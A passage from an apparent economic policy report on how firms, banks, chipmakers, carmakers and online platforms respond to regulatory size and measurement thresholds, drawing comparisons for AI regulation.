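Aghion and colleagues' stronger argument is that the cost estimates depend little on the spike. The estimates come from comparing firms well below 50 employees with firms well above it, so a few false declarations near the threshold hardly affect them. Garicano and colleagues had also repeated their estimate with payroll data, and the fixed cost changed but the per-worker cost stayed close to the original.

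The 2.3% per-worker cost may reflect more than regulation. It corresponds to about 9% fewer firms at each size above the threshold than a straight line on a logarithmic chart would predict. In the model, the rules account for the whole shortfall, so anything else that makes larger firms scarce in France, such as limited finance or families who want to keep control, would also count as a cost of regulation. Accurate headcounts cannot settle this, because the dispute is over how many large firms there would be without the rules.

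The reply also mentions a 2022 extension by Garicano and his co-authors that allows firms to under-report their headcount. They assume that a firm that does so faces a fixed chance of detection and a fine that grows with the number of workers it hides, and that the largest firms always get caught. Under these assumptions, under-reporting changes the estimated fixed cost but not the per-worker estimate. Under-reporting near the threshold therefore doesn't bias the 2.3% figure, though a wrong guess about the straight line still could.

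Each side also claims that the works council evidence supports it. Aghion and colleagues say the jump in works councils at 50 declared employees confirms that declared size is the relevant measure. Declared size is a good guide to which firms comply, but not to which firms the rules kept small.

Askenazy and colleagues have good evidence that under-reporting causes most of the spike, but weaker evidence that the threshold does not hold back growth. They compared firms that really had 50–54 workers but declared fewer than 50 with firms of the same size that declared 50 or more. The two groups grew similarly afterwards, but the under-reporting firms had been growing much faster before and might have kept doing so without the threshold. Ten years later, these firms were almost as likely as the others to declare 50 or more, which suggests that many owners use under-reporting to delay the duties.

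The paper does not claim that the duties cost nothing. A manager who lies to avoid a works council presumably dislikes having one. But the manager may mainly want to keep control or avoid paperwork, and neither motive implies a loss to the economy.

### A wider bulge from 30 to 49

Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025) found the same difference between the sources in *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l’approche des seuils d’effectif ?*, a study by the French government's policy institute, France Stratégie. They counted 1,213 firms with 49 employees and 537 with 50 in the 2018 tax forms. They found no comparable break in payroll data, whether they used full-time equivalents, average employment or the headcount on 31 December. They consider the payroll figures clearly better, partly because a third of the tax forms leave the headcount blank.

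But the payroll data do contain a low, wide bulge. The paper fits a straight line on logarithmic scales to firms with 12 to 150 workers, excluding those with 30 to 70. On average between 2015 and 2022, there were about 4,370 more firms with 30 to 49 workers than the line predicted. If all these extra firms had crossed the threshold, France would have had 15% more firms with at least 50 workers in 2018.

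Firms in this range also grew a little less often. Of those with 46 to 49 workers in 2015, 39% had reached 50 three years later. Among firms with 36 to 39 workers, 40% reached 40, and among those with 56 to 59, 48% reached 60. The share normally rises with size because adding the same number of workers is a smaller proportional change for a larger firm.

These results are consistent with some real restraint, but the 4,370 figure is uncertain. If the true distribution curves gently, a line fitted to its two ends will pass below the middle, making medium-sized firms seem too numerous even without a threshold. It is also unclear why an owner with 31 workers would stop hiring because of duties that begin at 50. Mikayelyan and colleagues acknowledge that there may be other economic or institutional causes and recommend interviewing firms to find out.

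Restructuring could explain the bulge without any loss of activity, so the authors looked for three ways of growing without crossing the threshold:

- **Splitting into several companies.** Independent firms close to 50 workers were no more likely than the general trend would suggest to belong to a group three years later.
- **Replacing workers with machines.** Capital per worker rises with firm size, but not unusually fast between 30 and 50 workers.
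- **Using contracts that don't count.** Firms near the threshold did not rely more on interns, apprentices or subsidised jobs.

French law limits the benefit of splitting a firm into smaller companies. Several companies can count as one "economic and social unit" under a court ruling or an agreement, and their workers are then added together. A unit with 50 or more workers must share profits with them even if each company has fewer than 50.

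Mikayelyan and colleagues could not test outsourcing because they lacked suitable data. This gap is important because a 2013 study they cite, by Perraudin, Thévenot and Valentin, found that between 1984 and 2003 French industrial firms had used subcontractors to avoid thresholds. A firm that hands its cleaning or deliveries to a contractor can expand without adding anyone to its own payroll, so it would look like a firm that had chosen to stay small.

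### The five-year rule

The PACTE law of May 2019 made the threshold less abrupt. Since 1 January 2020, a firm counts as having crossed a threshold only after five consecutive calendar years at or above it. If it falls below for one full calendar year, the five years start again. The law also moved many duties to a common set of thresholds at 11, 50 and 250 employees. It extended the use of the social security system's headcount, but the labour code's own count still applies to some duties, including the staff committee.

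The rule removes one reason to under-report, because a firm with a temporary rush of orders no longer has to start sharing profits. But a firm that has had more than 50 employees for four years could restart the count by staying at 49 for one year.

The break in the tax forms has become smaller. In 2016, 39 firms declared 50 or 51 employees for every 100 that declared 48 or 49. That number rose to 41 in 2018, 45 in 2019 and 52 in 2022. Mikayelyan and colleagues suggest that the five-year rule may have made owners less anxious about declaring their true size. But the ratio started rising before the rule took effect, so the rule cannot be the whole explanation. Another possible reason is that since 2018 the social security agencies have sent firms an official headcount, which they can copy onto the tax form.

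Payroll data show no matching change. The estimated excess of firms with 30 to 49 workers was 4,137 in 2018 and 4,792 in 2022. Firms grew faster after 2018, but they did so at most sizes, most likely because the job market was strong. A firm that first reached 50 workers in 2020 would not have completed its five years until the end of 2024, so the figures end too early to show whether owners cut back as the deadline approaches.

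## Do US banks hold their assets below regulatory thresholds?

Since 2010, when new duties began at $10 billion in assets, many US banks have slowed their growth just below that size. Most seem to have eventually crossed the threshold, often by buying another bank. A bank's assets are harder to misstate than the headcount on a French tax form, because the bank files its balance sheet with regulators every quarter and examiners inspect its books. Researchers therefore mostly accept the reported figures and study how banks keep their assets down.

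### What begins at each threshold

Congress set the thresholds in the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, its main response to the 2008 financial crisis. They apply to total assets, which include loans, securities and cash.

| Threshold | Duty that began there | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Yearly stress tests run by the bank, with published results | Since 2018, only for banks above $250 billion |
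| $10 billion | Supervision by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Still in force |
| $10 billion | Cap on debit card fees (the Durbin Amendment) | Still tied to $10 billion, but the Federal Reserve must rewrite the cap |
| $50 billion | Stricter capital and liquidity rules, further stress tests and yearly plans for winding up the bank | Steps at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion took its place in 2020 |

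In a stress test, a bank estimates its losses and remaining capital in an imagined recession. The consumer bureau sent mid-sized banks a second set of examiners, with a 924-page manual. *Regulatory Tripwires* (Zywicki, 2026), a paper critical of such thresholds, confirms that the bureau's supervision still starts at $10 billion in assets.

The debit card cap reduces a bank's income rather than adding paperwork. When a customer pays by debit card, the shop's bank pays an "interchange" fee to the customer's bank. For banks with more than $10 billion in assets, the Federal Reserve (the Fed, the US central bank) limited this fee to 21 cents plus 0.05% of the purchase, plus 1 cent for fraud prevention. On a $38 purchase that comes to 24 cents, compared with an average of 44 cents in 2009.

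In late October 2026 a federal appeals court struck down the cap, according to Law360's *8th Circ. Says Fed Must Rewrite Debit Swipe-Fee Cap*. A North Dakota truck stop brought the case (KFGO, *Appeals court upholds ruling in favor of North Dakota truck stop*, 2026). Merchants have long argued that the Fed set the cap too high. If the new cap is lower, crossing $10 billion will cost a bank more than it does now.

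The rules at $10 billion measure size in different ways. Alvero and colleagues explain that the stress tests used average assets over four quarters, while the debit card cap uses assets at the end of the calendar year. The consumer bureau generally takes over a bank after four consecutive quarters above $10 billion and gives it up after four below. A bank could in principle escape the cap by shrinking briefly each December. But Alvero and colleagues found nearly the same results using year-end assets as using quarter-end assets, so brief dips are probably not the main form of avoidance.

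A bank can't avoid the $10 billion threshold by splitting in two, because the rules count the combined assets of the whole group. But Zywicki describes financial technology companies and banks designing partnerships largely to avoid it. A small bank can issue the cards and collect the uncapped fees while its partner finds the customers.

### Bunching below $10 billion

Bankers had talked for years about avoiding $10 billion in assets, but there was little systematic evidence of it until Morgan and Yang (2016) published *Fear of $10 Billion* in Liberty Street Economics. They compared bank sizes over roughly five years before and after the Act, counting each bank once per quarter. Of the observations between $9 billion and $11 billion, 48% were below $10 billion before the Act and 77% afterwards. They found no such shift between $7 billion and $9 billion or between $11 billion and $13 billion,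 so a general change in bank sizes is an unlikely explanation.

Morgan and Yang also followed banks with between $9 billion and $10 billion in assets. Before the Act, 25 of 167 quarterly observations (15%) came just before a bank crossed $10 billion and stayed above it for the next four quarters. After the Act, 16 of 217 did (7%).

These numbers fit banks delaying their crossing at least as well as banks staying below the threshold permanently. Both rates could arise even if every bank in the range eventually crossed. If the chance of crossing were the same each quarter, the average wait would be about 20 months at 15% and about 41 months at 7%.

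The evidence also comes from fewer banks than observations. The data are quarterly, so a bank that stays at $9.5 billion for five years appears 20 times, and the 217 observations after the Act represent only about ten banks at any one time. Morgan and Yang report that the change in the size distribution was significant at the 99% level, but the standard version of their test assumes that observations are independent. Successive quarters of the same bank are not independent, so the true uncertainty must be larger.

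*Bank Audit, Regulatory Costs and Strategic Growth* (Vijayaraghavan and Wu, 2021) found that banks also grew more slowly near a much lower threshold, the $500 million in assets above which a bank must have an audit. The effect was weaker among banks that paid more to borrow. An audit may reassure lenders, so these banks could recover some of its cost by borrowing at lower rates.

### Crossing by merger

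In *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021) found that banks grew more slowly as they approached $10 billion in assets, then faster as they crossed it. They slowed their growth mainly by taking in deposits less quickly, and crossed the threshold mainly by acquiring other banks, which were larger and riskier than the usual targets. An earlier policy brief on the same question, *Bright Lines*, found that banks near the threshold also paid more for their acquisitions than similar banks had before the Act.

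A bank can cross a notch in one step by acquiring another bank. Alvero and colleagues estimate that crossing becomes worthwhile at about $11 billion in assets, so a bank with $9.5 billion that buys one with $2 billion skips the unprofitable range.

Few banks stayed below $10 billion permanently. Of 93 banks that had reached at least $8 billion before 2015, only three were still under $10 billion at the end of 2016. This may make avoidance look rarer than it was, because some of the 93 may have passed $10 billion before the Act existed and so never had to choose whether to stay below the threshold. The low count is still striking, because banks that reached $8 billion in 2014 had only about two years to pass $10 billion.

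Staying below $10 billion slowed the growth of banks' securities holdings and lowered their return on assets. Ballew and colleagues found no matching change in small-business lending or in loan interest rates. Holding fewer securities is a plausible way for a bank to limit its size, because it can sell securities more easily than it can turn away regular borrowers. However, a study they discuss, by Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, found that banks just below the threshold charged more for syndicated loans, which several lenders make together. Dhasmana (2026), in *Regulatory Thresholds and the Supply of Small Business Credit*, reports that loan spreads rise after a bank crosses the threshold.

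Ballew and colleagues mostly compare banks of different sizes with one another, which weakens their results. When they also controlled for permanent differences between banks, the estimated effects stayed about the same size but were no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to a loss of statistical power, since many banks appear in the data only before or only after the Act. That explanation is reasonable, but the banks near $10 billion after 2010 may simply have been different from those near it earlier.

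### A study that found no avoidance

Kay, Manuszak and Vojtech (2013), in *Bank Profitability and Debit Card Interchange Regulation*, looked for avoidance of the debit card cap and found none. Two of the three worked at the Federal Reserve and the third at the US Treasury. They took banks that had between $5 billion and $10 billion at the end of one year and checked how many had passed $10 billion by the end of the next:

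| Year | Banks with $5–10 billion at the start | Share above $10 billion at the end | Number of banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 36 | 8.3% | 3 |
| 2010 | 35 | 5.7% | 2 |
| 2011 | 38 | 5.3% | 2 |
| 2012 | 37 | 5.4% | 2 |

The paper treats 2011 as the first year banks could have responded, because the Fed did not settle the details of the cap until the middle of that year. The share of banks that crossed the threshold barely changed after 2010, and banks with $10 billion to $15 billion in assets did not become more likely to shrink below it.

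The last column explains much of the disagreement with Morgan and Yang. If the cap had halved the chance of crossing, one bank a year would have crossed instead of two, and no statistical test could reliably detect that difference. The range is also very wide. A bank with $6 billion in assets has no reason to limit its growth yet, so including it dilutes any response among banks with $9.5 billion.

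Kay and colleagues also compared growth rates. In 2011, banks with $5 billion to $10 billion in assets grew by 2.3%, the same as all banks. In 2012, they grew by 1.6%, compared with 4.1% for all banks. Slower growth is what one would expect if banks were avoiding the threshold, but the gap could easily be due to chance.

The choice of earlier years for comparison also matters. Kay and colleagues compare 2011 and 2012 with two years of crisis and recession, when few banks were growing much. Morgan and Yang's earlier period starts around 2005 and includes the end of a boom, so slow growth after the crisis could explain part of the fall in crossings that they report. It explains the pile-up below $10 billion less convincingly, since they found nothing similar at neighbouring sizes.

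The wide range and the small number of banks explain Kay and colleagues' result better than the fact that their data end in 2013, since Alvero and colleagues found that bunching began soon after the Act. Banks probably responded quickly because they can sell securities or reduce short-term borrowing within months. Kay and colleagues suggested repeating the analysis as more banks approached the threshold. The later studies with narrower ranges deserve more weight on this point.

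### How much do the rules cost?

Banks complained loudly about the cost of Dodd–Frank. Alvero and colleagues proposed to judge that cost by what banks did instead of what they told researchers. In their model, a bank can grow only by paying more for its funding, and the rules cost it a share τ of its profit. If N is the threshold and n is the size that the marginal bank would choose without the rules, then:

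τ = 1 − (1 + x)e^(−x), where x = ln(n/N)

At the $10 billion threshold, the estimate of n is $10.97 billion, which makes x about 0.093 and the additional cost, τ, about 0.41% of profit. At $50 billion, the estimate of n is $52.4 billion and τ is 0.11%. The second cost estimate is much less certain, since it is only a little more than twice its standard error. At the comparison sizes of $20 billion and $40 billion, the estimated costs are close to zero.

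A typical bank in the data earns about 1.6% of its assets in a year. For a bank with $10 billion, the estimated cost is therefore about $650,000 a year. A bank with $50 billion bears the costs of both the $10 billion and $50 billion thresholds, which total $4.16 million a year, or the pay of 52 compliance officers. Only about $0.9 million of that total comes from the $50 billion threshold. Zywicki attributes all of it to that threshold, which overstates the threshold's effect nearly fivefold.

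Alvero and colleagues also looked directly at banks' expenses. They found that spending on items such as staff, lawyers and data processing did not clearly rise for banks above $10 billion compared with smaller ones. But accounts leave out some costs, such as the profit a bank gives up when it must hold more capital. The comparison is also unreliable when banks choose which side of the threshold to be on, because those with the most to lose from regulation may stay below it and be counted as unaffected.

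#### Were banks' own claims inflated?

Alvero and colleagues set their estimates of 0.41% to 0.52% of profit beside nine earlier surveys and calculations. Only four of them gave a figure:

| Source | Basis | Cost as a share of net income |
|---|---|---|
| Bank Director Magazine | Survey of 10 banks | 9.9% |
| American Action Forum | Estimates in official rule notices | 1.8% |
| Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis | Cost of hiring more staff | 1.1% |
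| JPMorgan and Citigroup | The two banks' own figures | 0.9% |

The paper suggests that banks exaggerate to win lighter rules. Banks do have a motive, and 9.9% is about 19 times the highest estimate from bunching. But the 9.9% figure comes from only ten banks. The two giant banks, which face the most rules, gave a figure less than twice the highest bunching estimate. The other two calculations did not come from surveys of banks.

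The comparison is also uneven because bunching can reveal only the costs that start at a threshold, while banks answering a survey may count the costs of all of Dodd–Frank, including rules that apply to banks of every size.

The debit card cap also suggests that the estimate from bunching is too low. Kay and colleagues found that interchange income fell by about 34% at banks above $10 billion, and that higher account fees offset roughly 30% of the loss. Interchange had supplied about 5% of these banks' main revenue, so the net loss was about 1.2% of that revenue. Profit is smaller than revenue, so the cap alone cost the average affected bank more than 1.2% of its profit. That is at least three times the 0.41% that Alvero and colleagues estimate for all the rules at $10 billion combined.

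Part of the difference may arise because most banks in Kay and colleagues' comparison were far larger than $10 billion, and a business lender that issues few debit cards would lose much less. But bunching can also understate costs, because some banks cannot easily adjust their size and others may cross early if they expect to keep growing. Banks probably did exaggerate, at least in the magazine's survey, but the true cost could still be well above half a percent of profit.

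### What happened when the thresholds moved

In 2018 Congress relaxed Dodd–Frank, and the following year regulators sorted large banks into new categories. These "tailoring" rules removed the threshold at $50 billion in assets and spread the stricter requirements over several higher thresholds. At $100 billion, a bank now faces a stress test by its supervisors every two years and new liquidity rules, which concern its ability to meet sudden withdrawals. At $250 billion, the tests become yearly and an additional limit on borrowing applies. Further requirements begin at $700 billion, and a separate category covers the US banks that regulators consider important to the global financial system.

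The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (Siedlarek and Wang, 2026) used this change to test whether bunching changed when the rules did. It compared quarterly bank sizes from 2016 to 2023, before and after the new system took effect.

| Threshold | Change in the rules | Bunching just below | Banks that grew past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | Removed | Faded | Rate roughly doubled |
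| $100 billion | Introduced | Appeared | 4 before, 5 after |
| $250 billion | Introduced | Appeared, more weakly | 2 before, 4 after |

Before the change, about 75% of the observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were below $50 billion. That share fell once the $50 billion threshold was gone. Observations between $80 billion and $120 billion were fairly evenly spread before the change, but afterward a cluster formed around $90 billion.

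This is stronger evidence than a single cluster would be. There are so few large banks that several could be just below $50 billion by coincidence, or because banks of that size share a type of business. But if banks weren't responding to the rules, it would take two well-timed coincidences for the cluster to disappear when the rule did and for another to form below the new threshold.

The difference between the new thresholds also makes sense. A bank that reaches $100 billion takes on two new kinds of duty, while one that reaches $250 billion mostly faces stricter versions of duties it already has. One new requirement at $250 billion is an extra capital buffer that regulators can switch on in good times, but US regulators have never done so.

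Government payments during the COVID-19 pandemic increased bank deposits, and inflation from 2021 raised the dollar value of assets. Both would have pushed banks past $50 billion even under the old rules. Alvero and colleagues' data end in 2019, before either change. Comparing the period after mid-2018 with the years before, they found that the estimated cost at $50 billion fell from 0.11% of profit to almost nothing. At $10 billion, where the stress tests ended but the debit card cap and the consumer bureau remained, the estimate fell by about half, from 0.41% to 0.22%. The relief therefore seems to have reduced bunching before the pandemic, although the later period covers only six quarters.

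The evidence at the higher thresholds is weaker. One bank that stays at $90 billion for the four years after the change adds 16 observations, so two or three cautious banks could produce much of the new cluster. Siedlarek and Wang draw no firm conclusion from the number of crossings at $100 billion and $250 billion, and they did not analyse $700 billion because only six banks came within $100 billion of it. The crossings do show that the new thresholds did not completely stop banks from growing.

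The Fed plans to raise some of its thresholds, which may soon provide another test of whether banks hold their assets below them, according to Berry (2026), in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*. The changes under discussion would raise the threshold for some requirements from $100 billion to about $150 billion, and another threshold from $700 billion to nearly $1 trillion, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026). As of 1 December, the Fed was also considering adjusting its own fixed-dollar thresholds every five years, as EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reports. Without such adjustments, inflation gradually brings more banks under the rules even if they have not grown in real terms.

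Banks told Reuters that crossing $100 billion in assets can cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Under Alvero and colleagues' formula, an annual cost of $30 million, about 1.9% of a typical $100 billion bank's profit, would keep any bank that would otherwise hold up to about $123 billion below the threshold. But so few banks are that large that finding none between $100 billion and $123 billion would be weak evidence of this effect.

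Mergers are a more promising source of evidence. Banks with $50 billion to $700 billion in assets announced only 33 acquisitions of other banks in the past decade, and lawyers and analysts expect more if the thresholds rise. But only Congress, not the Fed, can change the stress tests for banks above $100 billion, so banks would still have some reason to stay below that figure, and bunching there might only partly fade.

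## When do firms reshape a product or a measurement to fall below a limit?

Most AI rules concern a single model, so limits on products are a closer comparison than limits on a firm's headcount or balance sheet. The designer of a chip or a car also knows the limit in advance and can aim for it. Chip and car makers have often changed the regulated number far more than what regulators cared about. The largest banks have taken advantage of the date on which they are measured, and online platforms have disputed which users to count.

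### AI chips

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China, mainly to slow the training of AI models with military uses. A chip needed a licence only if it had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The processing score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Link speed is the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that must constantly share results.

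| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB per second) | Memory speed (TB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4.8 |

Nvidia's A100 chip had a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia introduced the A800 for Chinese customers, which was essentially the same chip with slower links. The H800 was a similar version of the more powerful H100. Both redesigns were lawful, but they reduced the risk only a little. Slow links make training less efficient, but engineers can partly compensate by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported doing this when it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

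In October 2023 the department dropped link speed as a condition, which brought both chips under the rule. It also began to limit performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, because a maker could otherwise have sold several small chips in place of a large one. For data-centre chips of ordinary density, some controls now began at a score of 2,400.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, 1.3% below that limit. Its density of about 2.9 was also just under a separate limit of 3.2. This time Nvidia gave up a lot, since the H20 has only 15% of the H100's processing score and is much worse for training. But the rule did not limit memory speed, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100 has. A chip running a finished model often spends most of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory, so the H20 could do some of this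 work faster than the chip it replaced.

In April 2025 the department told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, as did any chip that matched its memory or link speed. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. That summer the government agreed to license the H20. In January 2026 it opened case-by-case licensing to chips with a processing score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's score, qualified on conditions that included testing by an independent laboratory in the United States. The department had set the limits above a chip that Nvidia already sold, so Nvidia did not have to design one to fit them.

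### Cars

The US "gas guzzler" tax starts at $1,000 for a car rated below 22.5 miles per gallon and rises to $7,700 in steps that Congress kept unchanged for decades. In *Car Notches* (2012), James Sallee and Joel Slemrod found more models than expected just on the favourable side of such steps, a sign that manufacturers fine-tune their cars to reach them. The tuning is lawful, and the cars may really use less fuel, but the saving can be trivial. Over 12,000 miles, a car that gets 22.5 miles per gallon uses about 2.4 gallons less than one that gets 22.4.

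Japan's fuel-economy rules set weaker targets for heavier cars, in steps, so a manufacturer could meet the rule by adding weight. Suppose the target falls from 17 to 16 kilometres per litre at 1,300 kilograms. A 1,290-kilogram car that achieves 16.5 would fail, but it would pass if the manufacturer added 10 kilograms. E2e, an energy research group, explains that carmakers gain from extra weight only up to the points where the target drops. Models therefore cluster just above each weight threshold.

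Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, used this pattern to show that the rules had made cars heavier. In an earlier draft, they found that 10% of vehicles in Japan bunched at the weight steps. They estimated the harm from the added weight, such as greater danger to others in a crash, at about $1,500 for each altered car sold and $700 million a year in total. Manufacturers had increased one of the risks from cars without breaking any rule. Japan's standard for 2030 replaces the steps with a smooth curve, so carmakers will no longer have a reason to aim for particular weights, although a heavier car will still face a weaker target.

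#### The gap between the test and the road

In Europe, carmakers improved their cars' fuel-consumption test results more than the cars' actual fuel consumption. Before 2007, no European policy depended directly on a car's fuel-consumption rating, which came from a laboratory test. EU carbon standards and national taxes then began to reward low ratings. In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, Reynaert and Sallee (2021) compared the ratings with on-road fuel consumption, using data from the Dutch company Travelcard, and found a steep increase in gaming. According to the trade magazine Lubes'n'Greases, the gap between test and road grew from about 10% in 2004 to about 40%.

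A gap of that size can cancel most of an apparent improvement. For example, a car's rated emissions might fall by 25%, from 160 to 120 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre. If its emissions on the road are 10% above the rating before the change and 40% above it after, they fall only from 176 to 168 grams, or by less than 5%.

Some of the gap may not be deliberate. Some technologies, such as switching the engine off at traffic lights, save more fuel in a test with long stops than in ordinary driving. But the old test also gave manufacturers a lot of freedom over details such as tyres and the state of the battery, and they had a new reason to use that freedom. Much of this was lawful. Volkswagen went further, in a case that concerned nitrogen oxides rather than fuel consumption. It admitted in 2015 that about 11 million of its diesel vehicles contained software that could detect an official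 test. In the United States, the software turned emission controls fully on only during the test, so the results understated emissions in ordinary driving.

Reynaert and Sallee conclude that buyers gained on balance from the gaming, even when it fooled them. Gaming was a cheaper way to comply than building more efficient cars, and manufacturers passed much of the saving on in lower prices. But the carbon the cars emit on the road, which is what matters for the climate, fell much less than the ratings suggested.

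The EU introduced a longer and more realistic test in 2017. It also required new cars from 2021 to record the fuel they use, which gave regulators a measurement from outside the laboratory. In the first recordings, petrol and diesel cars used about 20% more fuel than in the test. Plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times as much CO2 as their ratings stated, largely because owners charged them less often than the test assumed.

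### The largest banks at year-end

International rules require the banks whose failure would most damage the world's financial system to hold extra capital. According to the European Central Bank (2023), regulators set the amount by combining fourteen indicators, such as size and dealings with other banks, into a score that places each bank in one of five buckets. Banks in higher buckets must hold more extra capital. The score is based on year-end data.

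The boundaries between buckets are notches. At a score of 230, for example, the surcharge rises from 1% to 1.5% of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. A bank with a score of 235 and €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets would need €5 billion less capital if it cut its score by under 3%, to 229, on 31 December. Pliszka and Schlam point out in *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?* that measuring amounts such as outstanding derivatives on a single date gives banks a reason to reduce them just for that date, a practice regulators call window dressing.

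*Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2022) finds that the largest banks reduced a range of activities at year-end, which lowered their capital requirements. Some banks in the EU cut back enough to avoid being classified as globally important. The banks mainly cut derivatives and their lending to and borrowing from other financial firms.

Behn and colleagues found larger year-end reductions at banks with more to gain from a lower score. Slow business at the end of December, which banks can cite as an explanation, wouldn't account for that difference by itself. The reductions were also larger where the balance sheet was easier to adjust. The Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, attributes around half of the year-end contractions it studied to window dressing, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window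 dressing’*. Ordinary seasonal changes could account for much of the rest.

This timing is lawful because the banks report accurate figures for 31 December. The risk falls for only a few days, but the lower surcharge lasts much longer. Other banks and investors may also find short-term funding scarce when the largest banks withdraw. Because scores are relative, a bank that shrinks its own indicators can raise the scores of banks that do not.

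Mid-sized US banks showed little sign of similar December dips around the $10 billion threshold for the cap on debit card fees, probably because they own different assets. A large dealer can let short-term loans to other banks expire and make new ones in January, but a regional bank cannot do the same with mortgages and business loans.

In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed replacing year-end figures with averages. Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets* reports that the Committee asked for views on using month-end, quarter-end or daily data, and preferred daily data. To lower a daily average substantially, a bank would have to stay smaller for much of the year, which would reduce the risk as well as the score.

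### User counts on online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. According to *Explaining VLOP* (Rijo, 2026), these services must assess each year whether they spread illegal content or harm elections, children or public health, and pay for an independent audit. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

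Under the EU's Digital Services Act, each service counts its own users and must publish the average every six months. The Commission then decides whether to designate the service, which has four months to comply if designated. Regulators can ask a company how it arrived at its number, according to the European Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025). But *What a Growing Telegram Disinformation Network Reveals About the DSA* (Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón, 2026) points out that the Commission has never adopted a binding counting method, although the Act allows it to.

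#### What is a user?

The law counts anyone who sees content that the service hosts for others, with or without an account. Different ways of applying that definition can change the total by far more than any plausible growth in users. The online fashion retailer Zalando argued that only about 30 million people engaged with listings from outside sellers, the part of its site that the law covers. The Commission counted 83 million across the whole site. In September 2025 the EU's General Court sided with the Commission because product pages looked the same whoever the seller was, which made it impossible to separate the two audiences. Rijo also notes that LinkedIn reports 45.2 million logged-in users and 132.5 million logged-out visits.

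Telegram, a messaging service whose public channels can reach very large audiences, is the best-known case near the limit. It declared 41 million EU users for the six months to February 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU in touch with Telegram as it nears criterion* (2024). That August it said only that it had significantly fewer than 45 million, without giving a number. The Commission's research centre began checking the claim. PhoneArena's *Telegram under scrutiny from EU officials about potentially lying about user count* reports that officials expected to find more than 45 million and considered the missing figure a breach in itself. A year later, Telegram's *User guidance for the EU Digital Services Act* still gave no number.

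Much of the dispute concerns which parts of Telegram the law covers. Telegram accepts only that some "non-essential elements" of its service may be online platforms. It counts public channels and groups but leaves out closed groups, some of which have tens of thousands of members, according to UnserTirol24's *Telegram im Visier des Staatsschutzes* (2026). Leaving out private messages is normal, but a closed group with 30,000 members is harder to classify. When the Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026, it left out private messages and counted only the 51.7 million users of the Channels feature.

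Even the count of public-channel users may be too low. Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón point out that anyone can view and search these channels without subscribing, and they question whether Telegram's figure includes everyone who does. Telegram's worldwide growth is another reason for doubt, since it claimed about 900 million users in 2024 and later passed a billion. If its EU users had grown at the same rate, 41 million would have become about 45.6 million, though Telegram may have grown more slowly in Europe.

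Via Baltica's *Estonia* reports that Estonia's justice minister has cited an independent count above the limit. But the Belgian regulator, which supervises Telegram because its legal representative is in Brussels, told Kroet (2025), in *Whatsapp faces strictest EU platform rules, but not Telegram*, that Telegram was unlikely to exceed 45 million at the time. UnserTirol24 reports that the Commission's check was still running in August 2026. Telegram may have under-reported, but the public evidence fits about as well with Telegram reading an unclear definition in its own favour. Neither would have made its audience smaller, so the risk the Act addresses did not fall.

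Other companies have declared user numbers only slightly above the limit of 45 million. WhatsApp reported 46.8 million in early 2025. The gaming platform Roblox reported 46.6 million before its designation in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. Either company could probably have found a way to count 4% fewer users if it had been determined to avoid the duties. There are too few platforms near the limit to test for bunching, and testing is even harder because some platforms don't give a number. The chat service Discord (2026) also says only that it is "well below 45 million".

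OpenAI's ChatGPT had passed 120 million EU users by late 2025, so the size of its audience was not in doubt. Slaughter and May describe a long debate over whether a chatbot could be a search engine under a law written before such products were common. The Commission decided in August 2026 that it could, and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply. Uncertainty about the legal category had the same effect as a low user count, though no one misstated the number.

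#### A service that really changed

Meta took a different route under the Digital Markets Act, a separate EU law that restricts the largest platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. The European Commission (2026) reports that Meta removed business users from Marketplace, its classified ads site, and limited it to sales between consumers. Marketplace then had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024, and the Commission released it from the law in April 2025.

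The redesign was lawful, and the particular risk did fall, since few businesses could still depend on Marketplace. But the businesses that Meta removed lost a place to sell, and a law meant to give business users fairer treatment contributed to their exclusion.

### What made these measures easy to shape

Firms responded most readily when the regulated number depended on something they could easily change. Nvidia could slow the links on an A100 and keep all of the chip's processing power, and a Japanese carmaker could add a few kilograms to a car more easily than it could improve the engine. But the tighter limits forced Nvidia to give up most of the processing power in the H20, and the rule had much more effect on training.

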